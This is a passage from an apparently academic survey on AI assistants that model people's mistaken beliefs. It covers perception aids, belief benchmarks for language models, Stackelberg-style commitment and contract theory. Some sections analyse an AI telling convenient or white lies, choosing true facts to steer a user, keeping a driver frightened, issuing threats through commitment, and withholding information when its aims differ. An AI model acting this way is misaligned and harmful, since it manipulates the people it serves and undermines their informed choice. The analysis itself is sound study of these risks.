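The formula contains no reward, so the assistant can apply it without knowing what the human is trying to do. To learn b̂ᴴ, the assistant watches her perform tasks, asks afterwards what her goal was, and looks for an interpretation of the observations that would make her actions sensible.

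Twelve people each performed four tasks, including the landing task with the exaggerated tilt indicator described earlier:

| Task | Problem | What the assistant did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | people saw one row of pixels at a time | showed informative rows first | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order (p < 0.01) |
| Driving | the picture kept freezing | showed a prediction of the current picture | higher scores, F(1,11) = 41.01, p < 0.001 |
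| Navigating a grid | people's maps lacked some objects | mentioned distinctive objects that were on the maps | reached the goal faster, F(1,11) = 18.02, p < 0.01 |
| Landing | people seemed to underestimate tilt | exaggerated the tilt indicator | less tilt, F(1,11) = 6.30, p < 0.05 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers' agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75, and their agreement that they could tell the picture was sometimes delayed fell from 6.83 to 4.25. In the landing task, people found it easier to tell when the craft was tilted (6.33, up from 5.67), but they did not feel significantly more able to straighten it.

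The navigation task shows why the assistant needs a model of the person. One version assumed that participants knew where every object was. It gave them true, specific information about objects that were missing from their maps, and they rated its helpfulness at 5.50, compared with 6.00 for randomly chosen objects (not a significant difference). The version that had learned which objects participants ignored scored 6.92.

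To measure beliefs directly, Reddy and colleagues also simulated a person finding her way around a house. Assistance raised the geometric mean of the probability she gave to her true position from about 0.18 to 0.49, and her success rate from 73 to 100 per cent. With the real participants, practice may explain part of the gain in navigation and landing, because the assisted rounds always came last. The researchers think the effect of practice was small, since performance jumped as soon as the assistance began.

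The method can show people something false to give them a true belief. If a player perceives only half of any tilt, the assistant shows 20 degrees when the craft is tilted by 10, and she concludes that it is tilted by 10. If she then learns to read the indicator properly, she will think the tilt is 20. But Reddy and colleagues report that people who adapt to the assistant tend to perform better. Nobody in the landing task went back to an ordinary indicator, though, where a habit of discounting the display would be dangerous.

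### Whether AI systems notice false beliefs

An AI can't correct a human's mistaken belief unless it notices the mistake. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) tests language models on requests that rest on such beliefs. For example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing module and asks the AI to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing.

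The benchmark has 390 such cases, covering software, education, cultural knowledge and personal preferences. The model sees the user's observation and request, but not her belief or the real situation. The researchers asked each model for the user's belief and for a solution in separate conversations. They then asked it to infer her belief and background first and use them in its solution. Finally, they repeated this with ten turns of earlier conversation as extra evidence. Averaged over the four domains, the scores out of 100 were:

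| Model | Belief, asked separately | Solution, asked separately | Solution after inferring the belief | The same, with ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45 | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26 | 5 | 11 | 28 |

Every model gave better solutions, on average, when it had to think about the user's belief first. General step-by-step reasoning did not have the same effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26 with it and 37 when it reasoned about the user. Supplying the user's true belief and background generally improved solutions, while supplying those of a different user made them worse. The models therefore seem able to infer more about users than they apply when someone simply asks for help.

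A language model wrote the users' beliefs and requests, and another, Qwen3.8-27B, graded the answers, including its own. Human graders agreed with Qwen's grades on 83 to 87 per cent of a sample. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Still, the problem also appears in real work. Ruan and colleagues examined conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47 per cent of the instructions incomplete or incorrect. The agents recognised the problem and adapted to it in only 19 per cent of those cases.

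The mistake may also be in something the user only mentions. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test this in *HumanAgencyBench* with 500 messages in which a simulated user writes a dense paragraph containing one false statement and asks for nothing in particular. They argue that correcting the statement supports the user's agency, since people who act on false information may work against their own goals. The 25 models scored 39.6 per cent on average, and xAI's models did best with 50.6. Models from the other developers typically neither repeated the false statement nor mentioned it. The newest models named in the paper are GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. A language model graded these answers too. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers five other behaviours, it agreed with the average human rating better than individual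 human raters did.

### When a correction is worth the interruption

Scoring higher on such a benchmark does not always help the user. A person who hears about every error in her world model has less attention for her work. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that a rescue commander who is told about every difference between two maps could lose track of the situation.

A household robot can shorten the list of errors to correct by keeping only those that matter for what the person is about to do. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, a simulated person comes home to find most of the objects in the house moved. The robot follows her and estimates where she believes the objects are, using the method described earlier, with an average error of 0.36 metres per object.

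The robot then picked out the objects that she seemed to be wrong about, and a language model chose which of them she should hear about before an activity such as cooking or doing laundry. When the language model considered the whole list at once, it found 86 per cent of the relevant objects, but only 56 per cent of its choices were relevant. When it considered one object at a time, it found only 41 per cent of the relevant objects, but 77 per cent of its choices were relevant. The researchers prefer the second method because they expect people to mind a missing notice less than a wrong one. That seems right for minor errors, such as a misplaced spoon, but not for dangerous ones, such as a gas tap left on.

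In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule, under which a robot should intervene only when a false belief blocks what the person is doing. In their example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then brings it to him from the refrigerator.

The models they tested were much better at staying silent than at intervening when needed. In simulated homes, GPT-5.4 stayed silent in 99.5 per cent of the episodes where nobody needed help, but intervened at the right time in only 10.6 per cent of those where somebody did. It completed the task in 3.8 per cent of all episodes. One video model, OneThinker, never intervened, but still scored 50 per cent because the benchmark's main score is the average of the rates for silence and intervention. The researchers' own system, MindClaw, keeps a table of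 where each object is and where each person believes it to be. It intervened correctly in about 36 per cent of the episodes that required it and completed 14.4 per cent of tasks, but completed none without the table.

The rule limits interruptions, but it may make the AI speak too late. In the room with two switches, nothing ever blocks the person who has them reversed, and in the corridor, the mistake becomes visible only at the cupboard. A better rule would be to speak if pL > c, where p is the probability that the false belief will lead her to a worse action, L is the loss if it does, and c is the loss from interrupting her. If an interruption takes 5 seconds and a wrong turn wastes 40, the AI should speak when p is above one eighth. If pressing the wrong switch could do lasting damage, it should speak at a much lower probability. But L depends on what she wants, so an AI that uses this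 rule needs to know more about her goal than one that tells her everything.

### Beliefs that resist correction

A person can reject a true correction without making a reasoning error. Suppose the woman with the cough is 95 per cent sure that the syrup works, and thinks the AI is right about medicines 80 per cent of the time. When the AI tells her that the syrup does nothing, her odds fall from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, so she is still 83 per cent sure, and she takes the syrup. Repeating the claim should not move her much further, because it is not new evidence. The result of a trial might move her further, if she trusts its source.

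The human's resistance to correction is also a safeguard, because the AI may be wrong. An AI that could persuade anyone of anything would pass on its mistakes as easily as its knowledge.

Dialogue can sometimes change even firmly held beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), cited by Sturgeon and colleagues, found that dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many had considered nearly impossible to change. But a driver or a rescue commander may not have time for a dialogue.

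### True facts chosen for their effect

In model reconciliation, the robot may tell the human only things that are true in its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, the same search would find convenient lies. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) gives the example of a rescuer who tells a teammate that a door is blocked when it isn't, because the lie explains the chosen route more briefly than the truth would. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) imagines a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make her eat healthily.

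Banning false statements does not remove the problem, because the search still selects facts for their effect on her opinion of the plan. Suppose the pharmacy also sells lozenges. The tablets cure a cough in two days but cause drowsiness, while the lozenges take four days and don't cause drowsiness. The woman knows none of this. The AI thinks she wants the fastest cure, so it tells her, truthfully, that the syrup does nothing and the tablets work, and she takes the tablets. But she drives a bus, and would have chosen the lozenges if she had known about them and the drowsiness.

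If the AI had been right about her goal, the omission would have done no harm, because the full list of facts would also have led her to the tablets. When the AI is wrong about her goal, the omission both harms her and hides the mistake. She takes the tablets, as the AI expected, and the AI becomes more confident that she cares only about speed. If it had described all three medicines, she would have chosen the lozenges, and the AI would have learned that it was wrong.

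Assisted Perception avoids this trap, even though it can show false images on a screen. Its assistant aims to give the person an accurate belief about the state, whatever she then does with it, so it has no preferred action to steer her towards. An AI that explains things in words could adopt the same aim. It would choose the facts that matter under any goal she might plausibly have, not just those that support its own plan. For the woman with the cough, it would add two sentences, about the lozenges and the drowsiness.

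## Planning around a mistaken model

Telling a person the truth can fail or come too late. On the fifth view of different world models, the AI treats the person's false belief as part of the situation, predicts what she will do because of it, and chooses the plan that works best given that response. In the room with two switches, an AI with access to the wiring could swap the wires before the person comes in. She would still usually press the right-hand switch, but it would now produce the safe state she wants.

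### The Helper-AI problem

Dimitrakakis and colleagues develop this view for two parties who share a reward function but have different models of the dynamics. Their motivating example is a self-driving car whose driver can take over. People often give too much weight to rare events such as crashes, so the driver may take the wheel when she should let the car drive.

The model, a *multi-view decision process*, is a tuple

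G = ⟨S, A, σ₁, σ₂, μ₁, μ₂, ρ, γ⟩.

S is the set of states, A the set of joint actions, γ the discount factor, and ρ the shared reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Party i believes that the starting state follows the distribution σᵢ and that the dynamics are μᵢ. The AI is party 1, and its model μ₁ is correct. The payoff uᵢ(π₁, π₂) is the total reward that party i expects from the policies π₁ and π₂.

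The AI first commits to a policy π₁, which the human can see. She replies with the policy that looks best in her own model, B(π₁) = argmax u₂(π₁, π₂). The AI therefore chooses π₁ to maximise u₁(π₁, B(π₁)). This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Dimitrakakis and colleagues treat the human's reply as the end point of a process in which she gets used to the car, rather than assuming that a real driver calculates it.

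Suppose the car can use three lanes, and the effort of taking over lowers the driver's utility by 2. She overestimates the risk of accidents, so she thinks the slow lane is best and expects a utility of 6 from it. Taking over would then give her an expected 6 − 2 = 4, so she takes over whenever she expects less than 4 from the car's choice.

| Lane the car uses | Real value | Value she expects | Her response | Real result |
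|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 10 | 2 | takes over, moves to the slow lane | 3 |
| middle | 8 | 5 | leaves the car alone | 8 |
| slow | 5 | 6 | leaves the car alone | 5 |

An AI that assumes she shares its model picks the fast lane and gets 3, which is worse than if she had driven the whole way herself. An AI that knows her model picks the middle lane and gets 8. If she has to decide whether to intervene before she sees which lane the car takes, the AI can do better by using the fast lane a third of the time and the middle lane otherwise. She then expects an average of exactly 4 and leaves the car alone, and the actual average is 8.67.

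The best joint plan is always worth at least as much as the best commitment, which is worth at least as much as the naive policy. Here the values are 10, 8.67 and 3. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also prove that the naive policy loses at most

2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best joint plan, where ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ adds up the differences in next-state probabilities for the state and actions where the two models differ most. This guarantee is weak. At γ = 0.95, the value in their experiments, it multiplies the difference by 800, while the total reward can't exceed 20. It therefore says nothing unless the differences add up to less than 0.025.

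A tighter bound is based on what the human does instead of what she believes. It depends on how far her reply differs from the one the AI wanted and how much her actions actually affect the next state. A driver with wild beliefs causes no loss if she would act the same way without them.

Another theorem gives a condition under which the AI gains from knowing the human's model. It starts from her reply to the naive policy. The AI would like to switch to its best response to that reply, but a full switch might change what she does, so it switches only partway. The guaranteed gain is larger when she strongly prefers her current reply, and when she thinks the AI's change of policy makes little difference.

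### Computing the commitment

Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in general. Her choice today depends on what the AI will do later, and the best policy may depend on which states they have already visited. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use an approximate method that starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state s and each human action a₂, a linear program finds the AI's best probabilities π₁(a₁ | s):

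maximise Σ π₁(a₁ | s) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

subject to Σ π₁(a₁ | s) Q₂(s, a₁, a₂) ≥ Σ π₁(a₁ | s) Q₂(s, a₁, â₂) for every action â₂.

The sums run over the AI's actions a₁. Q₁ is the value of a pair of actions in the AI's model, and Q₂ is its value in the human's model. Both values take into account what the AI and the human will do afterwards. The constraint makes the human willing to choose a₂. The algorithm solves one program for each a₂ and keeps the best solution. In the lane example, the program for "leave the car alone" gives the fast lane a probability of one third.

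The researchers tested the method on a motorway and on a 5 × 5 grid where the human and the AI gather food and maintain a shelter. The simulated human could override the AI but incurred a penalty for doing so. On the motorway, she overestimated the probability of an accident, by a factor of 25 in the runs that varied the penalty. On the grid, she thought diagonal moves were especially likely to go wrong.

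An AI that accounted for the human's mistaken model of the world did considerably better than a naive AI that assumed her model was correct, and better than leaving every decision to her. When the penalty for overriding the AI was small, the naive AI did worse than a human in full control, because she kept overriding it and incurring the penalty. As the penalty rose, she intervened less and the results approached the joint optimum. Randomised policies did slightly better than deterministic ones.

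In these tests, the AI knew the simulated human's model exactly. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that an AI can help even when its beliefs about the human's model are inaccurate. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) drops the assumption that the AI knows the human's reward. Its assistant recommends choices to a simulated person planning a day trip or managing stock. The assistant did better when it inferred and allowed for the person's biases than when it didn't, and significantly better than systems that first learned the person's reward function and then took over the decisions.

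Zhu and colleagues built an assistant for forgetful users that also plans this way. It takes the users' unreliable memory as given and maximises the task reward minus a penalty for its interventions.

### Contracts when the agent is wrong

Unlike the AI in an assistance game, an agent with costs of its own has to find the work worthwhile, so the principal offers a contract that ties payment to the outcome. Three conditions are standard:

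- *Participation*, also called individual rationality: the agent expects to do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it.
- *Incentive compatibility*: the agent expects the action that the principal wants to be at least as good for it as any other action.
- *Limited liability*: payments are never negative, so the agent never has to pay the principal.

The participation and incentive compatibility constraints depend on what the agent expects, even if the agent is wrong. Suppose effort costs a worker 0.2 and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. A firm pays her w if she succeeds and nothing otherwise. If she thinks effort gives her a chance p of success, she makes the effort when pw − 0.2 ≥ 0.2w, so the smallest payment that induces effort is w = 0.2/(p − 0.2). The firm knows the real chance and expects to pay 0.8w.

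| Chance of success she expects with effort | Payment on success | Firm's expected cost | Net gain she expects | Net gain she really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

The pessimistic worker does very well, as long as the firm still wants her effort. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.6, so the firm will pay 0.8 for it only if a success is worth more than about 1.33. The optimistic worker gains nothing from her job, when she could have earned 0.05 on average by making no effort.

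Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, extend this problem to a sequence of decisions. The principal knows the real dynamics μᴾ, while the agent plans with its own dynamics μᴬ. The contract b(s, s′) pays the agent when the world moves from state s to state s′, and c(s, a) is the agent's cost. At the last step, the cheapest contract that makes the agent choose action a solves

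minimise Σ μᴾ(s′ | s, a) b(s, s′)

subject to −c(s, a) + Σ μᴬ(s′ | s, a) b(s, s′) ≥ −c(s, a′) + Σ μᴬ(s′ | s, a′) b(s, s′) for every other action a′, and b(s, s′) ≥ 0.

The principal calculates her cost using the real dynamics, but the contract must satisfy the agent's incentive constraint under the dynamics the agent believes in. The agent can also choose to "terminate", which costs the agent nothing and pays nothing, so a contract that is incentive compatible also satisfies the participation constraint. The principal solves one optimization problem for each action and picks the action that leaves her best off. She then works backwards through the earlier steps, adding the agent's expected future gains to the incentive constraint.

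Yılmaz and colleagues compared cases where the principal and agent shared the same beliefs with cases where their beliefs differed, using 20 random problems with five states, three actions and three steps. When beliefs differed, the principal promised higher total payments but expected to pay less. She was better off than with a well-informed agent, and the agent got less than it expected.

In the worked contract, the promised payment and its real cost to the firm rise and fall together, because the firm can pay only for success. If it can pay for other events too, it can promise more while expecting to pay less. Suppose the worker knows the real chances of success, but thinks effort also raises her chance of winning an industry prize from 1 to 21 per cent. In fact the chance is 1 per cent whatever she does. The firm can then promise 1.00 for the prize and nothing for success. She expects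 a net gain of 0.01 and makes the effort. The promise is three times the usual 0.33, but the firm expects to pay only 0.01, and on average she loses 0.19. The participation and limited liability constraints do not protect her, since she accepts willingly and never pays the firm anything. The linear program searches for such events, which probably explains the pattern in the simulations.

In this work, the principal has a correct model of the world and the agent has a mistaken one. The human is the principal in an assistance game, so the results apply when, for example, an engineer understands a factory better than the AI system she uses there. They don't cover an AI that knows more than its user, because then the principal, who writes the contract, has the mistaken model.

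### Learning what the agent believes

In the learning version, the principal does not need to know the agent's model at the start. She has a finite list of candidate models and initially gives each the same probability. In each episode, she samples one according to her current beliefs and offers the contract that would be best if the agent held that model. She then observes what the agent does and updates her beliefs using Bayes' rule. As in inverse soft Q-learning, the agent's choices are the only evidence of what it believes.

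Yılmaz and colleagues ran this for 200 episodes with 300 candidate models. When each episode had three steps and the list included the agent's true model, the principal's beliefs converged on it. With one step per episode, she sometimes kept giving weight to wrong models because she rarely or never saw the agent in the situations that would have ruled them out. When they left the true model off the list, her beliefs did not settle, even though one candidate was very close to it. Statistical closeness was also a poor guide to profit, since candidates about equally close to the true model could lead to quite different losses.

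### Mistakes that survive experience

The agent in these simulations never learns, although the outcomes keep contradicting its model. A real worker would notice the contradiction. The optimist who is certain that effort guarantees success will learn that she is wrong the first time she fails, and the contract that relied on her certainty will stop working.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define which mistakes can last. Each player has a set Θ of models that she considers possible, and the true one may not be among them. For one player without private signals, the misfit of a model θ is

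K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))].

The sum runs over her actions x, and σ(x) is how often she takes each one. Q(y | x) is the real probability of consequence y given action x, Q_θ(y | x) is that probability according to θ, and the expectation is over the real consequences. A strategy σ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if it is optimal given some belief that puts weight only on the models in Θ with the smallest misfit. If Θ contains the truth and the data identify a single model, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

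Suppose the worker thinks that effort leads to success either 40 or 50 per cent of the time. She succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so she settles on 50 per cent, the closest figure she considers possible. The firm then has to pay her 0.67 instead of 1.00. If she had considered 80 per cent possible, she would have learned the truth and the payment would have fallen to 0.33.

Because of the weights σ(x), experience can't correct beliefs about actions a person never takes. Suppose the worker knows that effort succeeds 80 per cent of the time but thinks that she would always fail without it. A payment of 0.25 is enough to get her to make the effort, though on average it only just covers that effort. She always makes the effort, so she never finds out that she would have earned 0.05 without it, and the firm can profit from her mistake indefinitely.

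False beliefs can also persist despite plenty of evidence. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a student performs twice and an instructor praises or criticises the first performance. The two performances are independent, so neither response has any effect. But a poor performance is usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one. The instructor doesn't allow for this and concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. Praise seems to work worse the more selectively the instructor gives it. If misrepresenting a performance s reduces the instructor's payoff by 1.8|s|, the instructor praises only performances more than about one standard deviation above average, roughly 16 per cent of them.

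A wrong model does not always lead to wrong actions. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a taxpayer who thinks each extra pound is taxed at the same rate at every income, when the rate rises with income. If she estimates that rate from her own tax bills, she gets it right for her current income and works the optimal amount. If she instead assumes that the rate on an extra pound equals her average rate, she works too much.

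If behaviour settles down, it provably settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, show that for an agent who maximises immediate payoff, the frequencies of the actions converge under mild conditions if there are only two actions, but may fail to converge if there are three or more.

Li and Oikonomou also give an example in which the agent's mistake harms the principal. Effort costs a worker 0.6. It earns the firm 1 with probability 0.86 and a jackpot of 2 with probability 0.001. Without effort, the firm earns 1 with probability 0.14 and never hits the jackpot. If the worker knows these odds, the firm can promise her 600 for a jackpot and nothing otherwise. Her expected pay exactly covers her effort, and the firm keeps 0.262 on average. Suppose instead she thinks the jackpot is just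 as likely without effort. She is wrong by only one chance in a thousand, but a jackpot bonus no longer motivates her. The firm has to pay 0.83 for each ordinary success and keeps 0.145 on average. As the chance of a jackpot shrinks towards zero, the firm's profit with the informed worker approaches 1.81 times its profit with the mistaken one.

The example works only if payments have no upper limit. If the firm could pay at most 2, as in the simulations by Yılmaz and colleagues, the jackpot bonus would add at most 0.002 to the worker's expected pay, and the firm could lose almost nothing.

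### Choosing an agent who disagrees

A principal who can choose her agent may prefer one with different beliefs. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) consider a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. The right policy is worth 1 to each of them and the wrong one 0, and the minister can find out which is right at a cost to himself. Suppose the cost is 0.3 and the president is 90 per cent sure of the answer. A minister who agrees with her expects to gain only 0.1 by checking, so he doesn't check, and her expected payoff is 0.9. A minister who thinks the odds are even expects to gain 0.5, so he checks and she gets 1.

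In the main model, the minister chooses what to learn about and how much, and his effort is proportional to the uncertainty he removes. His prior also biases his final decision. The best minister leans the same way as the president, but less strongly. Ilinov and colleagues find that choosing such a minister works as well as paying him for particular decisions, and that payments for results can't improve on it. But the president has to know what each candidate believes, and only the minister bears the effort of the research.

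The benefit comes from moderate disagreement. If the parties rule out each other's beliefs, there is no optimal contract. *Contract theory in a VUCA world* (Hernández Santibánez and Mastrolia, 2018) studies a firm and a manager who are unsure how volatile a project's returns will be. Each considers a set of probability distributions and judges a contract by the worst case in that set. Suppose the manager is sure the returns will be calm and the firm is sure they will be turbulent. The firm offers a good salary if the returns are calm, but if they are turbulent, the manager must pay the firm whatever brings its total to a fixed sum M. The manager signs because he thinks the second clause will never apply, and the firm, which is sure it will, can make M as large as it likes.

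*Moral hazard under ambiguity* (2015) contains an earlier form of this result and the comment that the two parties do not "live in the same world". Hernández Santibánez and Mastrolia call the situation unrealistic, since nobody should hire a manager with such a different view of the market. Limited liability would prevent the unlimited transfer, but the firm would still expect to pay nothing for the work. If the two sets overlap, the firm can no longer avoid all risk this way.

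### Possibilities one party has not thought of

The manager considers turbulence and rejects it, but a person who is *unaware* of a possibility gives it no probability. A contract that mentions the possibility may alert her to it. *Partial Awareness* (2018) points out that one party may therefore prefer to leave such a clause out.

Economists have studied whether a better-informed party should reveal or withhold what the other party has not considered. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) summarises several results. In Filiz-Ozbay's model (2012), an insurer has a reason to mention some risks in the contract and stay silent about others. In Auster's model (2013), the principal knows of events that would show how hard the agent worked, but the agent has not thought of them. If she uses these events to set incentives, she gives up the profit from the agent's ignorance.

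*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) makes the principal the unaware party, which is closer to the position of a person who hires an expert or uses a capable AI. She doesn't realise that some kinds of agent exist, and the agent can tell her about them before she offers a menu of contracts. No agent tells her if she has overlooked only agents who can do the work cheaply, but the agent is willing to tell her if she has overlooked only expensive ones. In a model by Lei and Zhao (2021), agents reveal only part of what the principal is missing, and less aware principals delegate more projects. An AI with the same reward as its user would have no such reason to withhold information, but an AI with even slightly different aims might.

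### Help or manipulation

The AI in the car and the firm with the prize both predict what a mistaken person will do and plan around it. The obvious difference is that the AI's plan gives the driver more of what she wants, while the firm gains from a plan that leaves the worker worse off than if she had refused the job.

A scheme that benefits people on average can still mistreat some of them. *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) describes a firm with two equally large divisions, in which a bonus costs the firm four times as much per dollar in Division 0 as in Division 1. If the firm announces a separate bonus for each division, the best amounts are 1/3 in Division 0 and 4/3 in Division 1. It can instead announce, truthfully, that half of all employees who meet their targets will get 1/4 and the other half 2, without saying that the amount depends on the division. The firm's payoff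 then rises from about 0.58 to 0.60, and employees' average welfare in the model rises from 0.42 to 0.46. But welfare in Division 0 falls from 0.17 to 0.02, because employees there work harder for a smaller bonus.

A better test is whether the plan would still work if the person knew about it. Haupt and Hitzig note that the firm gains only if employees can't work out that their pay depends on their division. The prize contract would fail as soon as the worker learned why the prize paid so well. The car's plan passes this test because the driver already knows the AI's policy when she decides not to take over.

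It also matters whether the AI would lose anything if the human learned the truth. The firm with the prize would lose, because it would have to pay 0.27 instead of 0.01. The AI in the car would gain, because a driver with correct beliefs would accept the fast lane and raise the value from 8.67 to 10. In the Helper-AI model, the best joint plan is never worse than the best commitment, so an AI that plans around a mistaken belief never has a reason to keep the human from learning the truth.

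Real people are harder to classify because one error can offset another. A driver might overestimate the risk of accidents and also react slowly. If she learned the true accident rate for average drivers, she might take over from the AI and drive too fast for her reactions. An AI that optimized only for results would then have a reason to keep her frightened, even though it shared her goal.

Commitment also makes threats possible. A car could commit to using the fast lane for the rest of the journey if she ever touches the wheel, and her exaggerated fear of that lane would make the threat effective. She would know the policy, so openness alone doesn't prevent such threats. The algorithm that Dimitrakakis and colleagues use avoids threats that would lead to a worse result for the AI if carried out, because it plans each later step for the best result from that point on. A planner that searched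 over all commitments might not avoid them.

Even without threats, the best commitment takes the driver to the limit of what she will tolerate. She values the mixture of fast and middle lanes at exactly 4, the point at which she would take over. If the AI is right about accidents, the mixture gives her 8.67, compared with 5 if she drove herself. If she is right, it gives her 4 instead of 6. Keeping to the middle lane would give her 8 if the AI is right and 5 if she is, so an AI with any doubt about its model has a reason to stop short of the limit.

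## Can mistaken beliefs be told apart from goals?

An AI that plans around a driver's fear of accidents has to distinguish that fear from a dislike of speed. An AI that corrects a false belief, or looks for the goal behind it, has to make the same kind of distinction. But a person's actions depend on both her beliefs and her goals, and different combinations can explain the same actions.

Suppose the AI in the room with two switches knows that one person in ten has the switches reversed. As before, β = 2, both goals are equally likely at first, and the right-hand switch leads to the unsafe state. The person presses the right-hand switch, and the AI applies Bayes' rule to the four possible combinations:

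| Her goal | Her belief about the switches | Probability at first | Chance that she presses right | Probability after one press | Limit if she keeps favouring the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | correct | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.107 | 0 |
| safe | reversed | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.088 | 0.1 |
| unsafe | correct | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.793 | 0.9 |
| unsafe | reversed | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0 |

After one press, the AI assigns a probability of 0.195 to her wanting the safe state. As the presses continue, this probability approaches 0.1, the share of people who mistake each switch for the other. Someone who wants the safe state but makes this mistake behaves exactly like someone who wants the unsafe state and knows the wiring, so the presses don't change the odds between these two possibilities from the original 1 to 9.

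Observing the human on a task with a known goal lets the AI distinguish mistaken beliefs from goals, as in the method of Reddy and colleagues. Suppose the AI asks her for the safe state and she presses the right-hand switch three times. The AI's probability that she has the switches mixed up rises from 0.1 to 0.98. When she next presses that switch for a goal of her own, the AI assigns a probability of 0.86 to her wanting the safe state.

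General knowledge about what people want can also break the tie. Suppose the AI knows that 99 people in 100 want the safe state. The odds between the two surviving combinations are then 0.99 × 0.1 to 0.01 × 0.9, or 11 to 1, and the AI concludes that she probably wants the safe state and has the switches reversed. The AI reaches the opposite conclusion from the same presses because of an assumption it could not have learned from them.

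### What richer behaviour adds

The room is an unusually hard case because, for each belief about the switches, there is a goal that would explain the same choices. Suppose instead that the AI asks the person which key she would press on each square of a corridor, without letting her try them. One key moves her left, one moves her right, and a third makes her wait. She wants to be at the right-hand end but has the first two keys reversed, so she mostly chooses the left key. Someone who understood the keys and wanted to be at the left-hand end would give nearly the same answers. But on the leftmost square, the left key would only push them against the wall, so they would choose it no more often than waiting. The person with the keys reversed expects the left key to move her right, so she strongly prefers it to waiting, and her answers about this square reveal her false belief.

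This inference assumes that she thinks the keys work the same way everywhere and that she cares only about where she is. If pressing a key can have its own reward, which may differ from square to square, a person with correct beliefs could give exactly the same answers.

That problem is a general one. Let Tᴴ be the dynamics that a person plans with, and let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The reward function

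r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ Tᴴ(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*. It works because her choices depend only on the differences in value between the actions open to her, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, and shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour determines rewards for states and actions only up to such a change, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to continuous states and actions.

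Shaping is harmless as long as the AI plans with the same dynamics as the person. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the equivalence fails when the transition probabilities differ, as they do when an AI tries to serve a mistaken person's goal in the real world. In the room, if γ = 1 and Φ is 1 in the safe state and 0 elsewhere, shaping turns a reward of 1 for the safe state into a reward of 1 for pressing the right-hand switch. So even an AI that knew for certain that she had the switches reversed would have to decide whether she wants the safe state, in which case it should press the left-hand switch, or likes pressing the right-hand one. It can rule out the second possibility by assuming that reward depends only on the state.

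Recent positive results also hold part of the problem fixed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work that recovers professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could take the reward as known (1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise), and they restricted the form of the beliefs. The same paper cites a 2021 proof that an observer can identify rewards up to a constant by seeing the agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, provided the observer knows which dynamics the agent is planning with in each. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an agent's whole world model, including how it assigns reward. Behaviour identifies this model only partially, but that can be enough for some guarantees about what the agent will do in new situations.

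### Any goal fits any behaviour

The results so far assume that the person plans well given her beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything that connects her goals to her actions, including her biases and false beliefs. The AI knows her policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

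Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that returns that policy whatever the reward. So without any assumption about the planner, the person's behaviour does not narrow down what they might want. They combine this with an earlier result to show that whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss. In the room, an AI that tosses a coin achieves exactly half, because its average loss is 0.5 whichever state she wants and the greatest possible loss is 1.

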